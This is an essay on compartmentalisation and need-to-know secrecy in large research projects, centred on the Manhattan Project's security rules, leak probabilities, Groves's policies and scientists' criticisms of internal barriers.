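# Compartmentalisation of information in large research projects: what it protects and what it costs science

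## What compartmentalisation is and how it works

Compartmentalisation is the practice of dividing a project's information so that each member can reach only the part their task requires. Armies and intelligence services used it long before scientists did; the Byzantine Empire guarded the secret of Greek fire, its incendiary weapon, in this way. It entered large-scale research in the United States during the Second World War, above all in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Scientists and officials have argued about it ever since. Supporters point out that a spy or a careless employee can give away only what they know, while critics object that research often advances when somebody learns something nobody thought they needed. Companies that develop the most capable AI models have recently put up similar barriers among their staff, which has revived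 the argument.

### Clearance and access

American agencies take their current definitions from President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for national security secrets. Classification is the official marking of information as secret, at a level that determines how people must handle it. The three levels are based on the harm officials expect from disclosure: Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a given level.

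A classification level applies to a document, while a clearance applies to a person. Under the need-to-know rule, people may access information only if their work requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. The order makes this a separate condition, in addition to a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement. A compartment is a body of information that only one group may access, and seniority does not entitle anyone else to see it.

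For example, an engineer who designs propellers at a naval laboratory might hold a Top Secret clearance. If she asked a colleague for a report on missile fuel marked Secret, a lower level, he would have to refuse because she doesn't need it to design propellers. A junior technician on the missile team could read the same report with only a Secret clearance.

Whoever holds the document makes the decision, which is hard because the colleague knows what is in the report but has only a rough idea of the engineer's problem. The engineer knows her problem but cannot tell whether the report would help. The order discourages excessive caution by requiring agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the conditions, and by allowing them to waive need to know for historians and former presidents. But it provides no method for recognising a need that neither party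 has noticed.

### External and internal secrecy

Compartmentalisation is the organised form of internal secrecy, which keeps information from some of a project's own members. Internal secrecy requires rules about who may talk to whom within the project, and it is aimed at insiders who use their legitimate access to leak, steal or sabotage. External secrecy keeps information from everyone outside the project, through measures such as fences, mail censorship and leaving papers unpublished.

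When President Franklin Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb programme in March 1942, he demanded "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as covering the existence of the Manhattan Project itself, which they hid from Congress as well as from Germany. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to strike down the project's budget unless the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told him what it was for. Stimson refused, and Engel eventually backed down. According to Wellerstein, the project's leaders had a practical reason to fear congressmen, because Germany probably could not stop the American bomb by learning of it, whereas Congress could cut off the money or force a public debate.

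Rules about keeping research secret from outsiders don't determine what a chemist in Chicago may tell a physicist in New Mexico. A laboratory can be closed to outsiders but fairly open internally, which is roughly what J. Robert Oppenheimer wanted for Los Alamos as its director. Most disputes about the Manhattan Project's secrecy involve this difference, and people who miss it tend to find the scientists inconsistent. The physicist Leo Szilard campaigned harder than anyone to keep fission research out of the journals, and later became one of the bitterest critics of compartmentalisation. These positions were compatible because the first concerned secrecy from outsiders and the second concerned secrecy between the project's own scientists.

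### The arithmetic of a leak

The security case for internal barriers rests on simple probability. As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose a project has 1,000 people, and each independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking everything they know at some point during the project. If everybody knows everything, a single leak loses the whole secret. The chance that all 1,000 keep silent is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14%, so the chance that everything leaks is about 86%.

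If the project is instead divided into ten sealed compartments of 100 people, the chance of a leak from each compartment is 1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 18%. The chance that all ten leak, and the project loses everything, is roughly four in a hundred million. The chance of at least one leak is still 86%, because the project has the same 1,000 people, each as likely to leak as before. But the division limits the size of the loss, which on average is just under two of the ten compartments.

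But somebody has to fit the parts together. Suppose that twenty people, two from each compartment, see everything. The chance that at least one of them leaks, which is enough to reveal the whole, is 1 − 0.998<sup>20</sup>, or about 4%. This is far lower than 86% but about a million times higher than the figure for sealed compartments, and nearly all of the risk comes from 2% of the staff.

Compartmentalisation sharply reduces how many pairs of people may discuss their work. Among 1,000 people there are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 possible pairs. If they are split into ten compartments of 100, each compartment has 4,950 pairs, which leaves 49,500 in total, about a tenth of the original number. Letting the twenty coordinators talk to anyone would restore a small share of the lost pairs.

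| Arrangement of 1,000 people | Chance that a given part leaks | Chance that everything leaks | Pairs who may talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments | 86% | 86% | 499,500 |
| Ten sealed compartments | 18% | 0.000004% | 49,500 |
| Ten compartments, twenty coordinators | 21% | 4% | 67,320 |

Dividing the project further reduces the risk to any given part and the number of pairs of people allowed to talk by roughly the same proportion. With twenty sealed compartments of fifty people, the risk would fall to about 10% and the number of permitted pairs to 24,500.

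Real projects differ from this sketch in ways that mostly weaken the protection. A foreign intelligence service chooses whom to recruit, and it will target the coordinators or the compartment that holds the hardest problem, so leaks are not random. They are not independent either, because a shared political conviction or one good recruiter can turn several people at once. The parts also have some value on their own, and an analyst who gets hold of three compartments may infer a good deal about the fourth. To guard against fragments being assembled, the US Information Security Oversight Office's order lets officials classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

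The count of lost conversations is also crude, and it could overstate or understate the loss. Most of the 450,000 pairs of people barred from talking would never have had anything to discuss, but a few might have held the two halves of a solution, and no formula can identify those pairs beforehand. The dispute over compartments therefore has to be settled from cases, most of which come from the Manhattan Project.

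### The project and its sites

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split readily and set off others in a chain reaction. Uranium-235 is suitable, but natural uranium contains very little of it. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which is unsuitable and so similar to uranium-235 that separating them is extremely laborious. The alternative is plutonium, an element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor. The United States pursued both materials at once, in different places.

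Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235. Engineers there ran three separation methods in parallel, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, and the town came to house the project's headquarters. Its plants had code names: K-25 for gaseous diffusion, Y-12 for the electromagnetic method, and X-10 for a pilot reactor that made small amounts of plutonium. Planners had expected 13,000 residents. By the end of the war Oak Ridge had more than 75,000, and K-25 alone employed 12,000 workers at its peak, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Site Selection*. Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium on an industrial scale. Los Alamos, in the New Mexico desert, designed and built the bomb.

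University laboratories supported these sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did much of the reactor science, and its physicists achieved a self-sustaining reaction in the world's first experimental reactor on 2 December 1942, according to the National Park Service's timeline. Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, developed the electromagnetic method that Y-12 used. Distance alone therefore kept many of the project's people apart. The planners wanted some of that distance. Wellerstein traces the choice of an isolated site for Los Alamos to a fear that universities were too porous to control.

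### Where the rules came from

Physicists were the first to try to keep fission secret, and they did so without official prompting. Early in 1939, soon after word reached New York that the uranium atom could be split, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on the subject quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard and his friends persisted, and by the end of March they had a plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish the date of discovery, but the journals would hold them back. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate freely among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark, but would be kept secret from outsiders.

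The proposed secrecy pact failed in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would comply. A mistaken press report had also led his group to think that the Americans were already publishing. In April 1939 the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, the number on which a chain reaction depends. Weart links that paper to the letters in which German scientists alerted their government to the possibilities of uranium.

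A year later, with Europe at war, the effort succeeded bit by bit. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors in February 1940. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that it can run. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the figure secret and agreed only when a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Whether publication would have changed the German programme is guesswork, but the Columbia value would have given its physicists good reason to doubt their own.

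Louis Turner of Princeton also agreed to hold back a paper, one that predicted what became plutonium. Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on neptunium, the first step along Turner's route. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. People who do not know why a fact matters are bad at protecting it, and this is a problem for every scheme that limits what people know.

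The protests over the Berkeley paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee, which released the harmless ones and passed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Weart puts Breit's move around the beginning of June; Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of 1945, dates Breit's first proposal to April. Both describe a voluntary arrangement run by physicists. Quist reports in *Security Classification of Information* that it inadvertently alerted a Soviet specialist, who noticed how few papers on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

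The government introduced barriers between one scientist and another. In June 1940 Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee, a group of mostly civilian scientists and administrators under Vannevar Bush, to apply research to weapons. It absorbed the government's small committee on uranium. The new committee adopted a compartment rule under which nobody would receive classified information "except that needed for the performance of the particular tasks" entrusted to them. Many military officers doubted that professors could keep a secret, and the committee adopted the rule because it needed those officers to share their problems. The decision had little to do with any known spy. The committee's secretary, Irvin Stewart, later judged that the rigid version of the rule had been unnecessary and had probably gone too far, since even separate programmes can have parts in common.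 He still thought it highly probable that the rule had made the armed services readier to trust the committee in its early days.

Quist concludes that scientific administrators first imposed compartmentalisation, partly to demonstrate reliability, although scientists later blamed the generals for it. The practice can be useful for reassuring a suspicious partner even if it never stops a leak, but that reassurance may be worth much less once the partner is convinced.

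The Army took over in June 1942 and formed the Manhattan District to run the work. In September it put the District under Leslie Groves, soon a general, whose own rule was strict need to know. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the principle that people could have only the information their jobs required stayed the same on paper. District regulations added that employees should work in small teams, "not being permitted to inspect or discuss the work being done by others". The larger change was that the Army extended compartments to almost everything, whereas Bush's organisations had applied them mainly to research. Army officers split up factory blueprints so that no one reader could grasp the whole plant. They told commercial firms not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers spread orders for raw materials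 over several suppliers.

Where two sites had to cooperate, a written agreement set out what they could share. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange only information that would benefit the work at both sites. The agreement excluded data on production reactors, weapons and timetables, and named the people who could take part in exchanges. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader travelled to Chicago. For needs that such an agreement did not cover, project leaders had to apply to the district engineer or to Groves.

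### Present American forms

Two systems now add compartments to the ordinary levels of classification. Sensitive compartmented information covers intelligence sources, methods and analysis. It is divided into control systems, which are divided again into compartments and sub-compartments, usually under codewords. The TALENT KEYHOLE control system, for example, protects satellite reconnaissance. Information at any classification level can be in a compartment, although people sometimes describe sensitive compartmented information as a level above Top Secret. A background investigation makes a person eligible, but entry to each compartment requires explicit permission and a further nondisclosure agreement, and officials keep a register of who has access. Special access programmes, which are common in weapons development, limit access more strictly than the classification level alone would require.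 Under the Information Security Oversight Office's order, only the President or a few named officials can create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access would not protect it. They must also keep the number of programmes to an absolute minimum and the number of people in each reasonably small. For an extraordinarily sensitive programme, an agency head may give access to the oversight office's director but none of the director's staff.

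## The case for strict need to know

Groves stated the idea behind these systems bluntly in his memoir, writing that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing ...". In the passage, which the National Counterintelligence Center quotes at length, he argued that compartmentalisation was "the very heart of security" and that it also made people work better by making them "stick to their knitting", or keep to their own task. The project existed to make a particular product, whatever else its members might have liked to learn.

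Either claim could be true without the other. Compartmentalisation can protect secrets and still slow the work, as many of the project's scientists complained it did. And a manager might want people to keep to their own task even on a project with no secrets.

Groves's rule also required managers to tell people things. In the foreword to his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025), Groves says that everyone on the project "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort". A manager who withheld a figure an engineer needed broke the rule, as did one who gave him a figure he didn't need. A defender of Groves can therefore answer many complaints by saying that somebody applied the rule badly, but only if people could tell beforehand what each job required.

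### Whom Groves meant to keep out

The first aim of secrecy was to keep information from the enemy. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Manhattan Project's leaders wanted to keep the Axis powers from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons at all. If Germany suspected nothing, it would be less likely to speed up its own research or send spies and saboteurs. The Allies could then use the bomb with the greatest possible surprise, which mattered most militarily. They therefore had to hide the purpose of a factory in Tennessee as well as the formulas. Keeping that purpose secret was easier because most of the people who worked there did not know what the factory was for.

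Groves wanted to keep information from many others besides the Axis powers. Project leaders assumed that the Soviet Union, an ally, would eventually learn of the programme and might spy on it. British officials and scientists who arrived in late 1942 found the Americans using compartmentalisation as a convenient excuse for withholding information from them. Groves also applied the policy to soldiers, civil servants and members of Congress.

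The need-to-know rule eventually justified telling some members of Congress about the project. As long as the money came out of general Army engineering funds, Groves could maintain that no legislator needed to know anything. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming financial year, which was too much to hide. Stimson, Bush and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February, and four senators heard the same account in June. These seven learned what the project was for, what it had cost and how destructive the weapon was likely to be. They then got the funding approved without telling most of their colleagues.

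This part of Groves's position is the hardest to defend on his own terms, because a legislator who votes on a budget needs to know something about what the money buys to do the job. The case for strict need to know is much stronger when the outsider is a foreign intelligence service.

### The jigsaw argument

Clearance could not protect the project by itself. The District hired thousands of people from all over the country and almost every background, and its officers thought some spies and saboteurs would probably get through. It was also short of trained scientists and technicians, so its leaders decided early on to weigh the risk a doubtful candidate posed against what he could contribute. A project that knowingly hires some risky people needs a second line of defence, and compartments provide one by limiting what any of those people can give away.

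Strict need-to-know rules also limit the damage done by people who mean no harm. When counter-intelligence officers traced leaks of classified information, they found that the cause was usually carelessness or ignorance. Background checks will not identify people who are going to talk too freely on a train.

In March 1946 Groves compared the bomb project to a jigsaw puzzle of 100,000 pieces, according to *Safe from Espionage* (1946), a short item in New Zealand's Gisborne Herald. A scientist who betrayed the project might reveal five or ten pieces, he said, and that "would mean almost nothing". On those figures, one traitor would give away at most 0.01 per cent of the puzzle, and a hundred traitors, each with ten different pieces, would give away only one per cent.

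At other times Groves worried a great deal about single pieces. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), another set of extracts from the memoir, includes his remark that the piecing together of published scraps was "a prime source of knowledge to every intelligence organization". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes his fear that stray phrases and place names would reach a central enemy network that could use them to reconstruct the project. Taken literally, this contradicts his view that fragments are worthless. The two views are compatible if compartments keep each person's share small and other measures, such as press censorship and the campaign against "loose talk", keep many shares from reaching the same collector.

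The jigsaw argument is weaker in assuming that all the pieces are worth about the same. A fitter at Oak Ridge may well have held five pieces out of 100,000. A physicist who understood how the bomb was supposed to work had something closer to the whole picture, from which a spy's employers could tell which other pieces to look for. The argument is therefore much more convincing for the project's factories than for the group that designed the weapon, where Soviet intelligence did find sources.

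### How the District divided the work

Under need to know, the District limited how much people were told as well as which subjects they were told about, so an engineer who needed a pump's operating pressure would get that figure without the report it came from. The District applied the same idea on the factory floor by using small teams and dividing blueprints, and to outside suppliers by scattering its orders for equipment and raw materials, so suppliers could not readily work out what their goods were for.

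Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission. Most workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and often did not know what their own building produced.

At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, officials went further and gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product, warning them that they were hearing it only so that they could do their jobs. Operators who thought they knew what they were making were presumably less likely to try to find out. Security officers throughout the District still had to ask people to guard a secret without telling them what it was or why it mattered, so they appealed to faith, patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

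Groves applied the same caution to his own papers. He gave his orders by word of mouth, and about twenty years after the war he told the journalist Stephane Groueff that he had written very few letters, because "if you put it on paper it became a security hazard". The oral history archive Voices of the Manhattan Project has published the interview.

All of this requires someone who can see what each part needs from the others. Groves was at first responsible only for building and running the plants that would make the bomb material. Over the autumn and winter of 1942, he and Bush also moved the research under the Army by letting the old contracts expire and replacing them. Groves said he wanted to avoid serious delays by keeping authority and responsibility in the same hands. The change also let one office decide what researchers in Chicago should be told about the work at Berkeley.

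The museum calls Groves the only person who knew about the entire project. That is probably a little too strong, since James Conant, the president of Harvard, and the physicist Richard Tolman advised him and moved between the sites on his behalf. Conant might spend several days in one section of a plant at Oak Ridge, and Tolman sat in on meetings at Los Alamos. They could pass on some information that the staff could not share across compartments. Still, the project depended heavily on Groves. In another interview with Groueff, also from Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves recalled reporting to Marshall in December 1942 and then not again until August 1943. He said he would have required reports if he had been in Marshall's place. He did not have a designated successor until about January 1945, when Stimson made him take one. If Groves had fallen ill in 1944, the same secrecy that made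 the project hard to betray would have made it hard for anyone to replace him.

### The agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos

The rule was easy to apply to welders but much less so to physicists, so Groves settled in writing, and in advance, what scientists at one laboratory could tell those at another. The June 1943 agreement is the clearest example, because each of the two laboratories had results that the other could use.

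Read literally, the agreement's requirement that an exchange benefit the work at both sites is stricter than need to know. A measurement that Los Alamos badly needed but that would not help Chicago would meet Groves's general rule and fail this one. The negotiators may not have meant "both" so exactly, and they also listed in considerable detail what the laboratories could and could not exchange.

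A scientist with a question for the other site had to send it through one of the people named in the agreement, who could use formal reports, secret correspondence, and visits or conferences. For the most sensitive matters, or when there was serious doubt about whether an exchange was proper, Oppenheimer or a group leader went to Chicago, so these exchanges did not let anyone from Chicago see inside Los Alamos.

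The negotiators wrote that their main object was "to maintain as rapid and effective interchange of information as possible". Groves could have argued that the rules served this purpose. A physicist could check a list to see whether a colleague needed a document, instead of guessing. Two laboratories now had standing permission for many exchanges that they would otherwise have had to request one at a time.

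A list drawn up in June 1943 could cover only what people then thought they needed. Tolman, Groves's own adviser, worried that same month that the rules might prove too tight. For example, the agreement banned the exchange of timetables, but a laboratory designing a bomb has to know roughly when the material for it will arrive and in what quantity. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information, Groves forbade discussion at Los Alamos of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though such information was vital to the laboratory. He seems to have broken the part of his own rule that promised people all the information their jobs required.

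### Keeping people to their task

Groves formed his view of scientists' working habits in the autumn of 1942, when he toured the laboratories at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley. He told Groueff that he was "horrified" to find how far they were from anything he could build with. They had not carried the research far enough, and they were working at a normal scientific pace. He wanted them to feel that the builders were waiting for their data. A manager in that position would see a chemist who spent an afternoon on a neighbour's interesting problem as delaying his own work.

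Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, offers the best historical support for this view. He notes that popular histories focus on the brilliance of the scientists, especially those at Los Alamos. Groves, he argues, understood that their contribution was crucial but only one of many critical components. If the Manhattan Project was mainly an industrial undertaking, it should be compared to building a fleet or a chain of refineries, where few people expect a pipefitter to work better for knowing the whole design.

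The project's troubles support Goldberg's view to a fair degree. When the first large magnets at the electromagnetic plant failed, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt bridging the gaps between the silver bands of its coil. They blamed the manufacturer's poor standards of cleanliness, a problem that no seminar on nuclear physics would have prevented. The gaseous diffusion plant depended on the barrier, a porous membrane that lets the lighter uranium through slightly faster, and for a long time nobody could make a good enough one. Groves eventually told Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the District, to start any project costing up to five million dollars that had the slightest chance of solving the problem. After one visit to the factory making the barrier, he had the process equipment removed so that production could restart using a later method.

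Groves also partly addressed the worry that compartments would hide problems. Under his standing instruction, anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day was to telephone him directly, bypassing all their superiors. But people could report only delays they could recognise, and a technician who did not know what his product was for would miss many.

The argument from industry also fits only work that somebody can specify beforehand and hand out in parts. In 1943 neither the design of the bomb nor the barrier was work of that kind, since the barrier was as much a research problem as a manufacturing one and the bomb's design could not yet be specified. Goldberg's point is a reason not to judge the whole project by the experience of its physicists, but it does not show that they were wrong about their own work.

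### Clearing Oppenheimer

A need-to-know rule gives no protection against a person whose job requires knowing nearly everything. The only barrier for the director of Los Alamos was clearance, and Groves overruled his own security officers to grant it.

Groves chose Oppenheimer as director in February 1943, knowing that Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance. Oppenheimer had given money to causes supported by the Communist Party, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former members. On 29 June Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating suspected Soviet espionage at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash set out three options. The Army could replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible, train a deputy who could take over from him, or keep him while letting him know how much it knew and giving him bodyguards who would also watch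 him. Pash recommended the third, reasoning that Oppenheimer would want to protect his reputation and his place in the project. That same month, in the agreement with Chicago, Groves had made Oppenheimer one of the few people who could carry the most sensitive information between the two laboratories.

Groves went to Los Alamos, gave a verbal order on 15 July to clear Oppenheimer, and confirmed it in writing on the 20th. In the order, which Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025) reprints from the memoir, he told the District to issue the clearance regardless of what information it held, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves thought Oppenheimer's potential value outweighed any risk. He told Groueff that there wasn't a better man, and that he had asked Bush and Conant, who did not like the choice, whether they knew of one.

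The decision had a precedent in early 1942, when the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed petitions it considered too radical, and Bush overrode the refusal. According to Wellerstein, Bush argued that scientists who might be security risks were perhaps better inside the project, sworn to secrecy and under observation, than outside it and free to talk. The same reasoning fits Oppenheimer, who had worked on the bomb since late 1941 and would have taken what he knew with him if the Army had dismissed him. Counter-intelligence agents accompanied him almost continuously during the war.

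Eleven years later a government board reviewed Oppenheimer's clearance and called Groves as a witness. In his *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), Groves agreed that his security officers "could not and would not clear him". He said he had read the original evidence himself because a security officer would not grasp the significance of much that went on in the project. Asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer now, he said no. Oppenheimer's usefulness had decided the matter in 1943, but Groves thought the Atomic Energy Act, the post-war law on access to nuclear secrets, did not allow usefulness to be weighed against danger. As he read it, a reasonable presumption of danger was enough to exclude a man, whether the chance was five per cent or ten.

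Groves wrote of all his security decisions that "Speed of accomplishment was paramount". By that standard, his case for compartments depends much more on the claim that they made the work efficient than on the claim that they protected secrets. If compartments delayed the bomb, the reasoning behind Oppenheimer's clearance would have obliged Groves to loosen them, however many secrets they kept.

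## The case against internal barriers

Like Szilard, most of the scientists who complained about Groves's rule accepted secrecy towards outsiders and objected only to secrecy within the project. The National Counterintelligence Center judges that compartmentalisation probably drew more criticism than any other part of the project's security. The loudest critics had come from university laboratories, where they could exchange results freely with colleagues worldwide.

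Groves conceded part of their point soon after the war. In February 1946, in testimony that Quist reprints, he told a Senate committee that the more a scientist knows in his own and related fields, "the better job he can do", but he thought military security overrode this benefit. In his memoir, however, he claimed that compartments had greatly improved efficiency. Both statements could be true only if distraction would have delayed the project more than ignorance did.

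### Complaints from inside the project

Szilard made the most specific accusation. On 10 December 1945 he told the Senate's special committee on atomic energy that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because American scientists had failed to realise that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. They had not put two and two together, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". The conclusion presumably required estimates of both how much uranium-235 a bomb needs and how much a plant could separate, since a plant that produces far too little for a bomb needing tonnes may produce enough for one needing a few kilograms. Szilard himself had worked on the reactor side. He had helped Fermi with the chain reaction and went with him to Chicago in early 1942, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*.

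Szilard's main evidence was a comparison with Britain. According to Leviero's New York Times report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, he said the Americans should have reached the conclusion by the autumn of 1940. Instead they learned it in mid-1941 from Britain, where the refugee physicists Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Franz Simon had worked without compartments. He also said security rules had stopped Americans from discussing plutonium production with Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process on their own.

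Britain's lead is better evidence than Szilard's figure of eighteen months, which was a guess. But the two countries differed in other ways too. Edward Condon, a physicist who joined the American uranium committee in 1941, recalled that Britain had left its bomb work largely to a small group of refugees (Weiner, 1968, *Edward Condon*). A few people working on one question can compare estimates without anyone's permission. The delay Szilard described began in 1940, when civilian scientists ran the American work under their own compartment rule, so Groves cannot have caused it.

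On another occasion Szilard said that compartmentalisation had not even been "too successful", because important matters gradually leaked through anyway. This is consistent with his testimony, because a project still loses a year if a secret reaches the right person through gossip a year late.

Condon arrived at Los Alamos in the spring of 1943 as Oppenheimer's second-in-command and resigned after about a month, not long after Groves had objected to Oppenheimer's discussing the work with Compton. Condon wrote that the security policy had a morbidly depressing effect on him and meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

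When Condon spoke to Weiner twenty-five years later, secrecy was only one of his reasons for leaving Los Alamos. His employer, Westinghouse, wanted him back to work on radar, which was already useful in the war when the bomb was still a gamble. Los Alamos was short of water and had only a diesel generator for power. Staff had to order equipment through an office in Los Angeles instead of contacting suppliers themselves, which caused delays. Groves wanted the scientists to join the Army. There was no high school for Condon's daughter, and he understood that nobody who moved in could leave until six months after the war. He could no longer say which reason had decided the matter. In the autumn after he left, he joined Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, where secrecy was also heavy but family life was easier, and stayed until February 1945. He could work behind the project's barriers when other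 conditions suited him, so his departure from Los Alamos is weaker evidence against them than his letter suggests.

Compton wanted to keep the compartments but let more people cross them. In December 1942 he worried that too little exchange was delaying solutions to problems, and he suggested to the government's uranium committee that it increase the number of "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization". In the imagined project of 1,000 people, doubling the number of these coordinators from twenty to forty would raise the number of pairs who may talk by about a quarter, from 67,320 to 84,780, but it would also nearly double the chance that somebody leaks everything, from 4% to 8%.

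Others made similar complaints in 1943. In the weeks after the agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller, who was working at Los Alamos part-time, thought the laboratory had inadequate links with the other sites. By early 1944 most of the staff had come to accept the policy as unavoidable.

James Franck, a German-born physicist, gave perhaps the fairest summary at a conference in Chicago in September 1945. He said the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy, and "in all honesty, we have to admit that they had to be". But he also described the project's wasted talent and lost time as a "stiff price". Groves told the Senate much the same five months later. Both men thought secrecy had been necessary and had made the scientists less effective, though neither put a figure on the loss.

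### The argument from unpredictable need

All these people complained about barriers to exchanges they already wanted. The general argument against internal barriers is mainly about exchanges that nobody thought to ask for, and nobody complains when those don't happen.

The case against internal barriers starts from the fact that research results contain errors. In a 1965 report that Quist quotes, the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that each separate study yields an approximate result and "inevitably contains some errors and omissions". Authors are also poor at finding their own mistakes, since they tend to check their work with the same assumptions that caused those mistakes.

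In *Science and Technology in a Democratic Order* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton described a norm he called organised scepticism, under which scientists withhold judgement on a claim, whoever made it, until they have examined the evidence and the logic. It is organised because scientific institutions demand it of everyone, so it does not depend on anybody's character. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because other experts scrutinised scientists' work closely, and he doubted that scientists were unusually honest. He also held that findings belong to the whole scientific community and that secrecy is the opposite of this norm.

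Mistakes are much more likely to be caught when more people check the work. If each independent reader has a one-in-five chance of noticing a particular mistake, three readers will all miss it about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> = 51%), but twenty readers will all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.8<sup>20</sup>). Colleagues in the same compartment are not fully independent, because they share assumptions, so one reader from outside may be as useful as several from within.

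The argument also depends on the premise that nobody can know in advance who holds the missing piece. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended it in *The Republic of Science* (1962) with a jigsaw puzzle, the image that Groves had used for the opposite purpose. Polanyi imagined a group of helpers who must finish a very large puzzle as fast as possible. If each takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, they will make almost no progress, because few pieces in any one share fit together. They do far better working in sight of one another, because each piece one helper places shows the others what might come next. Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment and thought scientists did the same when they responded to each other's results. If one person directed all the helpers, he argued, they would achieve little more than that person could alone.

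The small shares that reassured Groves were, for Polanyi, the reason the helpers could not finish.

Under a need-to-know rule, researchers must name a task that requires a piece of information before they can see it. They can do this only if they already suspect that the information is relevant, so the rule blocks exchanges that neither side could foresee. Critics conclude that these are the most useful exchanges.

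That conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Foreseeable exchanges, such as the production schedules that Groves kept from Los Alamos, may well matter more than the surprises. The loss also depends on how common useful surprises are. Ten sealed compartments of 100 people prevent about 450,000 pairs from talking. If one in 100,000 of those pairs would have found something that saved a month, the barriers delay the project by four and a half months, but at one in a million the delay is about two weeks. Nobody knows the rate, though it is surely higher among physicists designing a new weapon than among the operators of a finished plant. And Polanyi's helpers can see the whole table at a glance, whereas a physicist has no time to read every report, so many of those conversations would never happen even without barriers.

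Merton and Polanyi were writing about science as a whole, where researchers publish openly, so their arguments apply most directly to external secrecy. But a secret project has already given up its outside critics, so its internal critics matter more. Quist points out that the Manhattan Project produced excellent results despite its compartments, and adds that it employed most of the Allies' leading nuclear scientists. It could therefore manage without outside readers better than most projects, but it also had more to lose by keeping its own experts apart.

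### How secrecy slows the work

Quist wrote his study for the people who classify information at the US Department of Energy and its contractors. He lists several ways secrecy slows research, and most of them come mainly from keeping results from outsiders.

One problem with internal barriers is duplication. People spend time rediscovering what others already know, which leaves less time for new problems. Secrecy is partly meant to cause this among foreign rivals, but between two laboratories in the same project it is mostly waste. Deliberate repetition can expose mistakes, but two groups that don't know about each other won't compare their answers.

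Condon told Weiner that Rossi Lomanitz, a young theorist, had done most of the calculations for shaping the magnetic fields in the electromagnetic separators. Security officers had the Army draft Lomanitz because they distrusted him. He had kept the theory in his head and in rough notes, so Condon had to reconstruct it from scratch at Berkeley. The officers were not enforcing a need-to-know rule, but less would have been lost if more people had understood the theory.

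Secrecy also prevents ideas from reaching other fields. Quist's examples of ideas that crossed fields include long-distance communication, which he traces back to Luigi Galvani's experiments on frogs' legs, and the use of X-rays against cancer. Advances like long-distance communication took generations, so a wartime project with two or three years to finish could reasonably ignore them, but a government that classifies research for decades cannot.

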